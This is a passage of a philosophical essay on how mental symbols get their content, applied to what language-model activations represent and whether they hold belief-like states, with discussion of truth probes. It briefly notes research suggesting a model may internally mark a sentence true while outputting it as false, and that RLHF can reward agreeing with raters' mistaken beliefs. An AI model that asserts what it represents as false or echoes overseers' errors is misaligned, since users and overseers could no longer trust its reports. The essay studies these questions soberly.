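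A causal theorist can avoid this by leaving sensory links out of the role. She has a fair reason to, since these are the links she wants to test. But then she no longer identifies the symbol by its total role, and she still has to say which links among the woman's symbols count.

### Schneider's defence of total role

In *Rethinking the language of thought*, Schneider and Katz (2011) say that the hypothesis's defenders have failed to specify how to sort mental symbols, citing Aydede and Jesse Prinz among others. Prinz also objected that functional roles vary from person to person, so Fodor couldn't use them without taking on the holism he had criticised in others. Schneider accepts that total roles vary, and argues that psychology can do without shared symbols.

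Schneider holds that a symbol's type depends on its role in the algorithms of the central system, Fodor's name for the part of the mind that combines information from different senses and can draw on anything the person believes. She expects cognitive science to discover these algorithms. We could then use the Ramsey-Lewis method to define each symbol by all the laws that mention it.

Schneider and Katz summarise three arguments for sorting mental symbols by their computational role. The first is that the classical theory of computation, on which the language of thought depends, sorts basic symbols this way. The second is that cognitive processing could not be symbolic unless symbols were sorted this way. The third is that without a kind defined by total computational role, cognitive science's explanations would be incomplete or its generalisations would have counterexamples.

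The "woodchuck" and "groundhog" symbols illustrate the last argument, because only the first makes people run away. If we counted only their shared effects, we would treat them as one symbol and wrongly predict the same behaviour in both cases. Whichever effect we leave out, two symbols could in principle differ only in that effect. But this shows only that we have to count effects that distinguish one of a person's symbols from another, not that every effect helps to define them.

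Rey compares identifying a logical symbol to identifying a chess piece. A few rules for drawing inferences to and from a negation are enough to identify the symbol for "not", just as a few legal moves are enough to identify a bishop. We don't identify a bishop by everything that players ever do with it. If every use of "not" counted toward identifying the symbol, psychologists couldn't say that different people make the same mistake with it.

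Schneider replies to the problem of sharing that some psychological laws concern what symbols refer to rather than the symbols themselves, and people can refer to the same thing even if they have no symbols in common. For instance, a psychologist can state that the moon looks larger to people when it is near the horizon, without asking which symbol each of them uses for it. According to Schneider, much of cognitive science explains a capacity such as memory by dividing it into simpler operations, which also doesn't require people to share symbols. Particular symbols matter when we want to explain why one person behaved as she did.

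A causal theorist can identify symbols separately in each person and then compare what they refer to. This is a good reply when reference explains the behaviour. But, as Rey argues, many generalisations depend on how people think of something and not only on what it is. People who believe in ghosts may behave in similar ways, although "ghost" refers to nothing. Every triangle with equal sides also has equal angles, but noticing one property isn't the same as noticing the other, even for someone who knows that they go together.

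Rey also doubts that total role can identify a symbol within one person. While Oedipus doesn't know that Jocasta is his mother, he keeps having new perceptions and drawing new conclusions, so the total role of his symbol for Jocasta changes. He still has to remember that Jocasta is his wife. Rey suggests that the symbol's physical form might explain this, as Fodor proposed, but then total role no longer makes it the same symbol.

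In *On Individuating LOT Symbols*, Gualtiero Piccinini questions whether anyone could discover a symbol's total role, since doing so might require testing the system under every possible condition. He would instead identify a symbol by what he calls its primitive computational role, which is how it affects the system's basic components and operations. People with the same basic architecture could then share symbols even if their beliefs differed.

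Schneider replies that physicists can't test every condition either. She also asks what the primitive role of a symbol would be in a brain, because neuroscientists have no clear way to sort the states of the central system.

Primitive roles would make symbols easy to share, perhaps too easy. Two computers of the same design respond to a given string of ones and zeros in the same basic way. But one might use the string for its record about dogs, and the other for its record about cats. They would share a symbol in Piccinini's sense, yet this wouldn't help us generalise about what they do with information about dogs.

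Gifford (2016), in *Structuring Thought*, drops the requirement that people share concepts. He identifies symbol types with sets of physical properties and argues that people can communicate if their concepts are counterparts, even if they have none in common. This removes one motive for functional typing, but a psychologist still needs to know which of the woman's symbols corresponds to which of her neighbour's.

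### Electrodes again

Functional typing seems to avoid the problem of brain interventions. An electrode might make some neurons in a dish fire in the pattern that dogs cause in the woman's brain. This firing would have to count as an "X" under physical typing, but it doesn't under functional typing, because it has no further effects of the right kind.

In her own brain, however, the pattern still has its role when an electrode causes it, and may even lead her to reach for a biscuit. If a narrow role makes the pattern an "X", the electrode has caused an "X". The electrode would still cause an "X" if dogs no longer could, so Adams and Aizawa's objection to asymmetric dependence remains.

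The theorist could require that each token have the usual narrow causes as well as the usual effects. This is better than the wide role because it rules out an "X" caused by an electrode placed directly on the "X" neurons, but allows one caused by a fox at dusk, which produces a dog-like pattern on the retina. But an electrode on the optic nerve could produce the same signals that a dog would. The resulting token would have the usual causes from that point on, and it still wouldn't depend on dogs.

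The requirement also makes the woman's behaviour harder to explain. If the electrode on her "X" neurons doesn't cause an "X", some other state with the same effects makes her reach for the biscuit. We would then need two explanations for what looks like the same action with the same immediate cause.

A wide role would exclude both electrodes, but only in the same way it made foxes depend on dogs in the machine with two wires. If dogs stopped causing "X"s, nothing would count as an "X", whatever the electrode did to her neurons.

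### Could a stone have the same symbols?

Functional typing requires that some things play a given role and others don't. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that this requirement is harder to meet than it seems, because every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules.

A machine might alternate between two states, A and B. Over four minutes, a stone's exact physical condition keeps changing, so we can call its states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, one for each minute. If "A" means being in s₁ or s₃, and "B" means being in s₂ or s₄, the stone goes through A, B, A and B, just as the machine does. Each physical state also leads to the next by the laws of physics. Grouped differently, the stone's states would match those of any other machine for those four minutes.

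We find the required structure by grouping things as we like, as in Newman's objection to Russell. Keeping the word "cause", as Lewis did, may not answer Putnam, since the stone's earlier states do help to cause its later ones.

Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that Putnam considers only what actually happens to the stone. The stone realises the machine only if it would also go from A to B in other circumstances. If the stone had been slightly warmer at the start, it might have gone through four other states, which belong to neither group.

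Chalmers recognised that this reply isn't sufficient by itself. An object with a reliable clock and a dial could meet the stronger requirement for any automaton without inputs. The clock would move the object through the right sequence of states even if something disturbed it, and different dial settings could represent states that the automaton never enters.

Chalmers therefore also requires the object to have the right internal structure. Suppose a machine has 20 units, each of which can be on or off, giving 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. An object that realises the machine must have a separate part for each unit, and these parts must affect one another correctly in every combination, including those that never occur. A stone almost certainly doesn't have such parts.

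This gives a defender of functional typing a good answer to Putnam. It may also help explain what Block's conversation machine lacks, since a single position in a tree of replies doesn't have separate parts that interact as a person's states do. But the answer makes holism worse if the theorist identifies a symbol by its total role. Two people could draw all the same inferences throughout their lives and still have different symbols, because they would have drawn different inferences in a situation neither ever faced.

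### Can what constitutes meaning have a mechanism?

Jason Bridges raises an objection about how a causal link can explain meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it using the simple theory that "X" means dog because dogs reliably cause "X"s.

According to Bridges, this theory is an account of what it is for a symbol to mean dog. Causal theorists usually also hold that a mechanism, such as the visual system, explains why dogs reliably cause the symbols that mean dog. Bridges argues that these two claims conflict. Being gold just is being the element with atomic number 79, so no mechanism explains why all gold has that number. Likewise, if meaning dog just is being caused by dogs, no mechanism can explain why dogs cause the symbols that mean dog.

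Rupert denies that a causal theory has to specify what meaning consists in. He argues that claims about what something consists in have implications about possibility and necessity that some naturalists find objectionable, and that natural scientists don't use such claims. This reply is doubtful, because the claim that gold is the element with atomic number 79 looks like a scientific claim of this kind. If a causal theory makes a weaker claim about meaning, Rupert also needs to explain how it can still show what gives a symbol its content.

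A causal theorist may have a better reply. Selling many copies is what makes a book a bestseller, so no mechanism explains why bestsellers sell many copies. But good reviews can explain why a particular novel sold well. Similarly, the visual system can explain why dogs cause a certain pattern of firing, and their causing it can be what makes it mean dog. Bridges could answer that psychologists want to explain why thoughts about dogs come from dogs, not only why a pattern of firing does. The theorist would then have to say that once we have explained why dogs cause the pattern and what gives it its content, nothing remains to explain.

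This reply requires a way to identify the pattern without mentioning dogs. Physical typing and a narrow role both provide one. A wide role doesn't, because being caused by dogs is then part of what makes a state an "X". We then can't explain why "X"s have dogs among their causes by appealing to the visual system.

Luzon's *The Euthyphro Challenge in Metasemantics* challenges functional-role theories and interpretationism in a similar way. The name comes from Plato's dialogue, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. On the theories Luzon criticises, a state has its content partly because of its role, but we ordinarily think it has its role partly because of its content. The woman's belief sends her to the refrigerator because it is about juice, so it seems wrong to say it is about juice because it sends her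 there.

A role theorist could distinguish the general role of a type of state from the effect of one token. The general role might give the belief its content, and that content might then help to explain this particular walk to the refrigerator. But this doesn't explain why states with that content generally send people to refrigerators. The role theorist has to answer, as the causal theorist did about dogs, that the physical workings of the brain explain why the states have those effects, and that their content is not a further cause.

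## What a language model's internal states could be about

Nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, so the examples so far have used imagined patterns of neural activity caused by dogs and foxes. But researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, such as a language model, change any of them and run the network again. If typing states physically or functionally could fix what they are about, this should be easiest to see in a language model.

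A language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It splits its input into words and parts of words, which engineers call tokens. This report calls them "text tokens" because philosophers use "token" to mean a particular occurrence. The model turns each text token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions in the text, and another network transforms the result. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to assign a probability to every possible next text token.

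A language model's weights are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. They determine how the model transforms vectors. The activations are the temporary values the model computes for a particular input. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) propose that activations refer to things in the world and can be true or false.

### What would count as a symbol?

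The strictest physical typing would require two occurrences of a symbol to have exactly the same activation values. A model would then have a new symbol in almost every sentence, because the vector for "Paris" changes with the words before it. Researchers usually look instead for a direction along which activation vectors can vary, and say that a feature is active when a vector extends far enough in that direction.

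Suppose each vector has only two numbers. To score a vector along a direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results.

| Phrase | Activations | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris, the capital of France" | (4, 1) | 4 | 3.2 |
| "the city on the Seine" | (3, 5) | 3 | 5.8 |
| "Paris, Texas" | (0.5, 4) | 0.5 | 3.5 |

If a feature is active when the score is above 2, the first direction groups the two phrases about the French city and the second groups all three, even though the activations are the same. We can ask whether the model has confused two places or has a symbol that covers both only if we use the second direction.

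One way to choose a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

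But the researchers chose the labels. They could also have labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. The players normally alternate, so a powerful enough probe could probably learn either set of labels, and we couldn't use its accuracy to determine which set matches what the model computes. If we name a direction "black square" because we trained the probe with that label, and then conclude that the direction means black square, we have typed it semantically.

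Interventions solve part of this problem. When Li and colleagues changed the activations that a probe relied on, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So the model uses this information, and the probe wasn't just working out the position from a stored record of the moves. Such checks matter more as models grow. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that larger models have more room for accidental correlations between activations and a given property. But an intervention can't distinguish between two labels that always apply together.

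Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled data, by describing each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Someone still has to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions about activations directly, but the answers are in ordinary language, so they also bring in meanings from outside. Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that engineers use the word "feature" both for an internal state and for what it represents.

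The functional alternative is to count activations as one symbol if they have the same effects on the rest of the model. Under Fodor's test for a single machine, two tokens count as the same symbol if replacing one with the other would never change the output. Researchers can try this on a language model by copying activations from one run into another. The test is too strict if taken literally, since almost any change in activations slightly alters some probability. If we allow small differences, one vector could match two others that don't match each other, as happened with the patterns of firing neurons.

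The approach can still give useful results. Two 2025 papers, by Ameisen and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues, traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku turns an input into an output. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the researchers found that the same core features are active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. They needed to know the languages to choose matching prompts, but not to establish that the same features were active.

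### The city and the word

Suppose researchers have found a feature, F, that is active whenever a text-only model processes text about Paris. To call it the Paris feature would assume an answer to the question of what it is about. We can try to answer that question with Fodor's conditions, although he didn't apply them to language models. The causal chain is:

Paris → text about Paris → F

Goldstein and Levinstein answer the complaint that language models have no causal contact with the world by pointing to a chain of this kind, from cats through text about cats to activations. Such chains exist, so F may well meet Fodor's information and actual-history conditions, but his asymmetric dependence condition is harder to meet.

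Suppose, for simplicity, that the string "Paris" is the only text that activates F. If the city stopped leading people to write "Paris", the string would still activate F whenever someone typed it. But if the string no longer activated F, the city couldn't activate F either, since it has no other route into the model. The law connecting the city with F therefore depends on the law connecting the string with F, but not vice versa, so F means the string on Fodor's conditions.

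One could object that the first change takes place outside the model. Fodor might count only changes in the thinker, as he could have done in reply to Greenberg's example of colder stars. But any change inside the model that stops the city from activating F also stops the string from doing so. Each connection then depends on the other, so F means neither the city nor the string. F could mean the city only if the city could activate F without any text, which is impossible in a text-only model.

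In real models, the string is also a less plausible candidate for F's content. "The French capital" and "the city on the Seine" might also activate F, and each could continue to do so if the others stopped. In that case, F resembles the machine with two wires and has no content under Fodor's conditions. Researchers can also activate F without any string by changing the model's activations directly, as an electrode can make neurons fire.

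Fodor might reply, as he did about retinal patterns, that the list of strings is open-ended and so can't be the content of a primitive symbol. For example, a prompt can introduce "Zog" as a name for Paris, and "Zog" may then activate F. But a model's possible inputs are finite. A vocabulary of 50,000 text tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, prompts of 1,000 text tokens. The list of those that activate F is therefore finite, though too long for anyone to write out. Even if Fodor could exclude the list as F's content, that wouldn't show that F is about Paris.

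The test is weak evidence that language models represent only text, because Fodor's conditions have the same trouble establishing that a person's thought is about the dog in front of her rather than the image on her retina. The test does show that anyone who thinks F is about Paris needs a different theory or an addition to Fodor's.

### Images, tools and later learning

Many models now process images as well as text, so Paris can also affect F through photographs, which don't depend on how people use words. But F would then respond to patterns of pixels as well as to strings, and would continue to respond to those patterns if the city's appearance changed, so Fodor's conditions still don't select the city as what F is about.

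Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and every movement she makes. Millions of people wear one from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect words with sights, sounds and movements, but it would have learned only from other people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is sufficient for reference. They also think neither is necessary, but that claim depends on whether training on text alone can supply the missing connection to the world.

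Tools make a bigger difference. Suppose a model can buy train tickets, and it buys one to Paris because F is active. If F meant only the string "Paris", a ticket to Paris, Texas, would do just as well, since it has the same string printed on it. An interpretationist can therefore say that taking F to be about the city better explains what counts as success. If the traveller complains about a wrong ticket, the complaint also becomes new input to the model, so an error about the city can affect what the model does next. However, the wrong ticket may frustrate the traveller's purpose rather than any purpose of the model's.

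If developers keep training a model, changes in how people use "Paris" can also change what F does. If people began to use the name for another city, F would keep its old effects until further training on new text altered them. That history affects F's content on a teleological theory but not on Fodor's.

### What does training select for?

Developers first train the model by giving it the start of an existing text, comparing its predictions with the actual next token, and adjusting the weights to make that token more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as a form of selection. Unlike genetic mutations, the changes to the weights aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this difference is irrelevant because training and natural selection both create a standard of success and failure.

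A model at this stage succeeds by predicting the text. If a novel puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model does better by predicting "Rome". Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly hold that predicting the next token is a function that stays within language and can't by itself connect a state to the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. For example, a model that represents physical laws should predict a physics textbook better than one that doesn't. This is plausible, but it may not determine the content of F. Suppose F was useful in training because it made the word "Seine" more probable in texts about Paris. The river's location explains why people write that word so often. But if nearly all writers had been wrong about the river, the model would have predicted their texts better by repeating the mistake. Millikan asks what had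 to be true for a state's effects to be useful, and in this case writers only had to use the word.

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a connection to the world in a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by criteria that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then use its predictions to reward the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the language model the function of producing true statements, and that a false answer misrepresents the world because the model has failed to perform this function.

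But if the rankers believe something false, the model earns a reward for agreeing with them. Its function could therefore be to say what they accept. One could answer that the rankers usually accept statements because the statements are true, so truth helps explain the rewards. But then truth and acceptance both help explain the model's success, and the theorist needs a principle for choosing between them, as with Neander's antelopes.

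People who give a model feedback also play the role of the teacher in Dretske's account of learning, which again raises the worry that the teacher's intentions might be what fixes the content. This is less of a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who ask whether a model's states have content of their own, not how content first arose. They point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because of what others have told them. A model could depend on people in the same way, but the content of human thoughts would still need explaining.

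People also reward a whole answer rather than a single feature, and thousands of features may have contributed to that answer. Landau and Keren say that to support a claim about what a model represents, researchers must identify the states that carry the content and explain how those states contribute to success and failure. To do this for F, researchers would have to find out which later parts of the model use F, and whether training preserved that use because of facts about Paris.

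Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models can also acquire functions from examples in a prompt. GPT-3, a text-only model, could supply numerical codes for new colours after seeing a few colour words with their codes. Whether an answer is correct depends on the colours, not only on which words usually follow others. Learning from a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that it works like a temporary adjustment of them. It is less like selection than learning from human feedback is, because the model may answer without any of its own attempts having been rewarded.

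### Inheriting the reference of words

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may refer to things because the text it learned from already has a history of use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, adapt one of their examples. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him.

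A language model also gets its words from people who use them to refer to things. The Paris test doesn't count against this view, because the string "Paris" already refers to the city when the model receives it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that this history may connect a model's words with earlier human uses, but objects that part of the account is underdescribed.

Even if this view is right about words, it doesn't extend easily to internal states. A photocopy of a book contains meaningful words, but the photocopier has no thoughts about the book's subject. Coelho Mollo and Millière assume that public words get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them. Saying that F is about Paris because it leads the model to produce the word "Paris" would reverse this order, since the internal state would get its content from the word.

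Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that even a language model's words have meaning. They argue that a speaker needs suitable intentions to mean anything by a word, and that language models can't have them. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. To refer to the emperor, he would have to intend to use the name as the people he heard it from did. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can be very undemanding, perhaps no more than an intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it.

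Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention of this kind isn't enough. In "A bat is stuck in the window", such an intention doesn't determine whether "bat" refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They add that a model represents "bat" with the same vector in both cases, but this is true only of the initial vector. In later layers the vector also depends on earlier words, so it can differ between a conversation about caves and one about cricket.

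They also argue that the same kind of network can process text, proteins or a fish's brain activity, and has no means of detecting which. Neurons that receive signals from the eye can't detect where the signals come from either. If that prevented internal states from having content, people's internal states would have no content.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that an implicit belief needs internal units that correspond to things in some domain and vary with the properties of those things. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), whose results Goldstein and Levinstein report, found something like this in Meta's Llama-2 models. They located directions that match where places are and when events happened, and individual units that track these coordinates. So a general description of how models learn to predict text doesn't rule out such states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that these units correspond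 to patterns in what people write about places rather than to the places themselves, but they would need to argue for that interpretation.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language called English\*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers had produced text with all the same statistical patterns, a model trained on that text would plausibly learn the same weights and give the same outputs. They use the case to deny that models respond to whether their outputs are intelligible. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept the example and say that "Paris" refers to different things when our model and the English\* model produce it. The case resembles Twin Earth. It is good evidence that a model's internal organisation doesn't fix what its words refer to, but not that they refer to nothing.

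### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes from conceptual role, so a model doesn't need reference to have meanings. They think models probably capture important parts of meaning. On their view, we have to examine how a model's states relate to one another to learn what they mean, because we can't tell from its architecture, training text or objective. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which surveys this debate, notes in support that people don't connect *justice*, *prime number* or *quark* directly with anything they perceive.

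Some experiments have found the kind of structure this view needs. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 text grids, each with a single 1 among 0s, and examples of words describing where the 1 was. Even when the examples included only northerly and easterly positions, GPT-3 could identify southerly and westerly ones. It therefore seems to have learned from text how the four directions are related.

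GPT-3 also continued the pattern when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched their ordinary directions. This is impressive, but it also illustrates Newman's objection, because the relations among north, south, east and west fit the rotated grid as well as the usual one. So the examples in the prompt had to show which word went with which direction. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise conclude that matching structure can contribute to reference but isn't enough for it.

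Comparing models with one another doesn't settle what their states represent. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which larger models organise their activations in increasingly similar ways because they all approximate the same reality. Landau and Keren object that two models could have the same structure even if that structure doesn't determine what their states represent. The similarity may also be smaller than it first appeared. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for the accidental correlations that come with size, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

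Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's state could mean *and* purely because of its role. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an AND gate, an electronic component whose output is on only when both inputs are on, has the same structure as such a state. But the gate may be controlling lights, not combining propositions. They argue that a state with this structure means *and* only if the states it joins already have contents that can be true or false. If they are right, a model can't first get its logical concepts from structure and then acquire its other contents.

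### Representing something, but what?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet important conditions from several theories: their internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support something like reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent and result from a form of selection. The studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku add evidence of reasoning, since the model combined separately stored facts to reach an answer. In these studies and in the Othello experiment, internal states do more than correlate with something that interests researchers.

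However, a state can meet all these conditions without it being clear what the state represents. Yetman, who offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, deliberately leaves open whether models represent text or the wider world. His first condition is that a state R carries information about something, z, which he measures by

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z).

H(R) is the average uncertainty about R, and H(R | z) is the uncertainty that remains once we know z. Suppose half the passages in a test are about Paris, and F is active in exactly those. Knowing whether a passage is about Paris then removes all the uncertainty about F, so F carries one bit of information about the topic. But if exactly those passages also contain a string from a certain set, F carries one bit about the strings too.

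Yetman also requires that the system be able to exploit this information, that doing so enable robust behaviour related to z, and that R play a part in the mechanism behind this behaviour. These conditions exclude many idle correlations. But when F leads a model to write "Seine", we can describe the behaviour as related to Paris or to certain strings, so we need to know what the output is about before we can use it to settle what F is about.

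In Othello, content about the board is inseparable from content about the list of moves. The rules and the list together determine the colour of each square, so a state that tracks a black square also tracks a complicated property of the list. Changing the activations alters both contents at once. An interpretationist could still say that the state is about the board, because a single arrangement of discs gives a simple explanation of many predicted moves. That argument is weaker if, as Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024, the model predicts moves using thousands of separate rules of thumb.

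Text about Paris is different, because some of it is false. Suppose a popular story gives the wrong date for the building of a bridge, while old, rarely quoted council records imply the right one. A state that tracked the most common wording would match the story, but one that tracked the bridge's history would match the records. If training had produced the second kind of state, and the model relied on it even when the story made the wrong date more likely to come next in the text, we would have a reason to think the state was about the bridge.

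## Whether language models have states that play the role of belief

A state that tracked the bridge's history would be about the bridge, but it would be a belief only if it also played the role of belief by responding to evidence and guiding inference and action.

Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model believes nothing, because all it does is predict which words follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that distinguishing true sentences from false ones could help a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar argument about representation. Levinstein and Herrmann's argument shows only that models could have beliefs. In some environments selection favours creatures that don't form beliefs, so Levinstein and Herrmann treat the question of whether models have them as largely empirical.

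### Four conditions for a belief-like state

We can find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by offering her a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A language model can't spend money, and we don't know whether it would want any. In a later paper, the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, therefore recommend looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that helps determine the output. They propose four conditions that such a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

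*Accuracy* requires that the sentences the state marks as true be mostly true, at least where we would expect the model to know the answer. A state that marked "Paris is in Peru" as true and "Paris is in France" as false couldn't help explain why a model answers geography questions well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, since a developer could fill that text with lies. They chose truth because it is easier to check and explains success better. Their condition is therefore similar to Davidson's principle of charity, while Lewis's version is closer to reasonableness. Researchers can apply the condition only to settled questions, so they can't use a sentence like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" as a test.

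*Coherence* requires the markings to fit together. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. The markings should also cover compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities assigned to the two should add up to 1.

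*Uniformity* requires the model to mark truth in the same way whatever the subject. Suppose researchers find a direction in the activations that separates true sentences about cities from false ones. If the same direction works for sentences about plants, they can try it on subjects where they don't know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Marks and Tegmark (2023) found different directions even for affirmative and negated sentences about cities, which is some evidence against a single direction.

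Uniformity is close to physical typing, since it counts two markings as the same only if one method of decoding the activations finds both. A functional theorist would ask whether the rest of the model treats the markings alike. If the model marks a sentence about cities along one direction and a sentence about plants along another, but reasons from both in the same way, both markings could play the belief role. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense. They include uniformity mainly because researchers couldn't find the beliefs without it, so a model that fails this condition may still have beliefs that are hard to measure.

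*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when producing its output. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined examples, a user who is leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change the activations so that the state marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on the state. This condition comes closest to the belief role, but it is the hardest to test, because the effect of a belief depends on what else is happening in the model. For example, an honest speaker and a liar both benefit from true beliefs but use them to say different things.

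None of the four conditions requires the state to respond to new evidence, though doing so is also part of the belief role. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss how a model's beliefs might change during a conversation but leave open whether to add a condition about this. It seems reasonable to add one. If a state still marked "The shop is open" as true after the user wrote that the shop had burned down, it would be a poor candidate for a belief.

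### Probes for truth

Earlier attempts to find beliefs in language models relied on accuracy or coherence alone. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who used accuracy, collected 6,084 true and false sentences about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They ran the sentences through Facebook's OPT-6.7b and trained probes to predict from the activations which were true. To check that a probe hadn't just learned about particular topics, they trained it on five of them and tested it on the sixth, and the probes did fairly well.

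Levinstein and Herrmann obtained similar results with a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true. The table gives the range of accuracy across three of the model's layers.

| Subject | Original sentences | Negations, after training without any negations | Negations, after training on the originals and on negations about the other subject |
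|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a sentence and its negation the same way, so it would be wrong about the negation whenever it was right about the original. For scientific facts, its accuracy on negations would be roughly 18 per cent. The actual probes scored about twice that, so they didn't simply ignore "not". But guessing would be right about half the time, so the probes had learned to detect something other than truth.

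Burns and colleagues (2022) relied on coherence, so they didn't have to label any sentences. They trained a probe on pairs consisting of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻. The probe assigned each a probability p, and training reduced the sum of two penalties:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The penalty on the left is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty on the right discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the total penalty is 0.16, and if they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the language model is. At best, the probe can show what the model believes, but not how strongly.

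Burns and colleagues' probes were often more than 80 per cent accurate, but only 62 per cent accurate on GPT-J, the one model they tested with the same basic design as the GPT series. The probes tended to be slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, which suggested that a model might represent a sentence as true while outputting that it is false.

However, a probe can avoid both penalties by assigning 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negation. Burns and colleagues rescaled the activations to prevent this, but it happened anyway in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests. In LLaMA's last layer, the probe assigned affirmative sentences 0.968 on average and negations 0.035, and its accuracy was about 55 per cent.

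LLaMA may have had beliefs that these probes failed to find. The models tested also date from 2023 or earlier, and a more capable model might mark truth more consistently.

Even an accurate probe might not measure beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. She can forecast prices well by reversing his predictions, but her forecasts aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't use them when he buys stocks. Similarly, a probe could extract a correct answer from activations that the model uses differently. The use condition would exclude such a probe.

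### True, widely believed or likely to be written

Truth probes also have a disjunction problem. Researchers can train and test a probe only on sentences they can label with confidence, and most of these are also widely believed, easy to check and acceptable to say. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe might learn to detect sentences that are true and commonly believed, or sentences that are either true or asserted in textbooks. Azaria and Mitchell's data includes the claim that humans have five senses, which many people learn at school but which isn't clearly true. If enough labels are mistaken in this way, a probe could score better by detecting what is in textbooks than by detecting what is true.

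The bridge example can help separate these properties. Suppose the popular story dates the bridge to 1850, but the council's records imply that it was built in 1862.

| Sentence | True? | Widely believed? | Likely to appear in text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is the capital of Peru. | No | No | No |
| Paris is not the capital of Peru. | Yes | Yes | No |
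| The bridge was built in 1850. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge was built in 1862. | Yes | No | No |

We can't tell which property a probe detects if we use only the two affirmative sentences about Paris. The negated sentence separates truth from being likely to appear in text, since few people write that Paris isn't the capital of Peru. Levinstein and Herrmann's negations include many true sentences of this kind. One possible explanation for the probes' poor results is that they had learned to detect something like how natural a sentence is to write. Negations don't separate truth from common belief, because people who believe a sentence generally reject its negation, so we also need sentences like those about the bridge.

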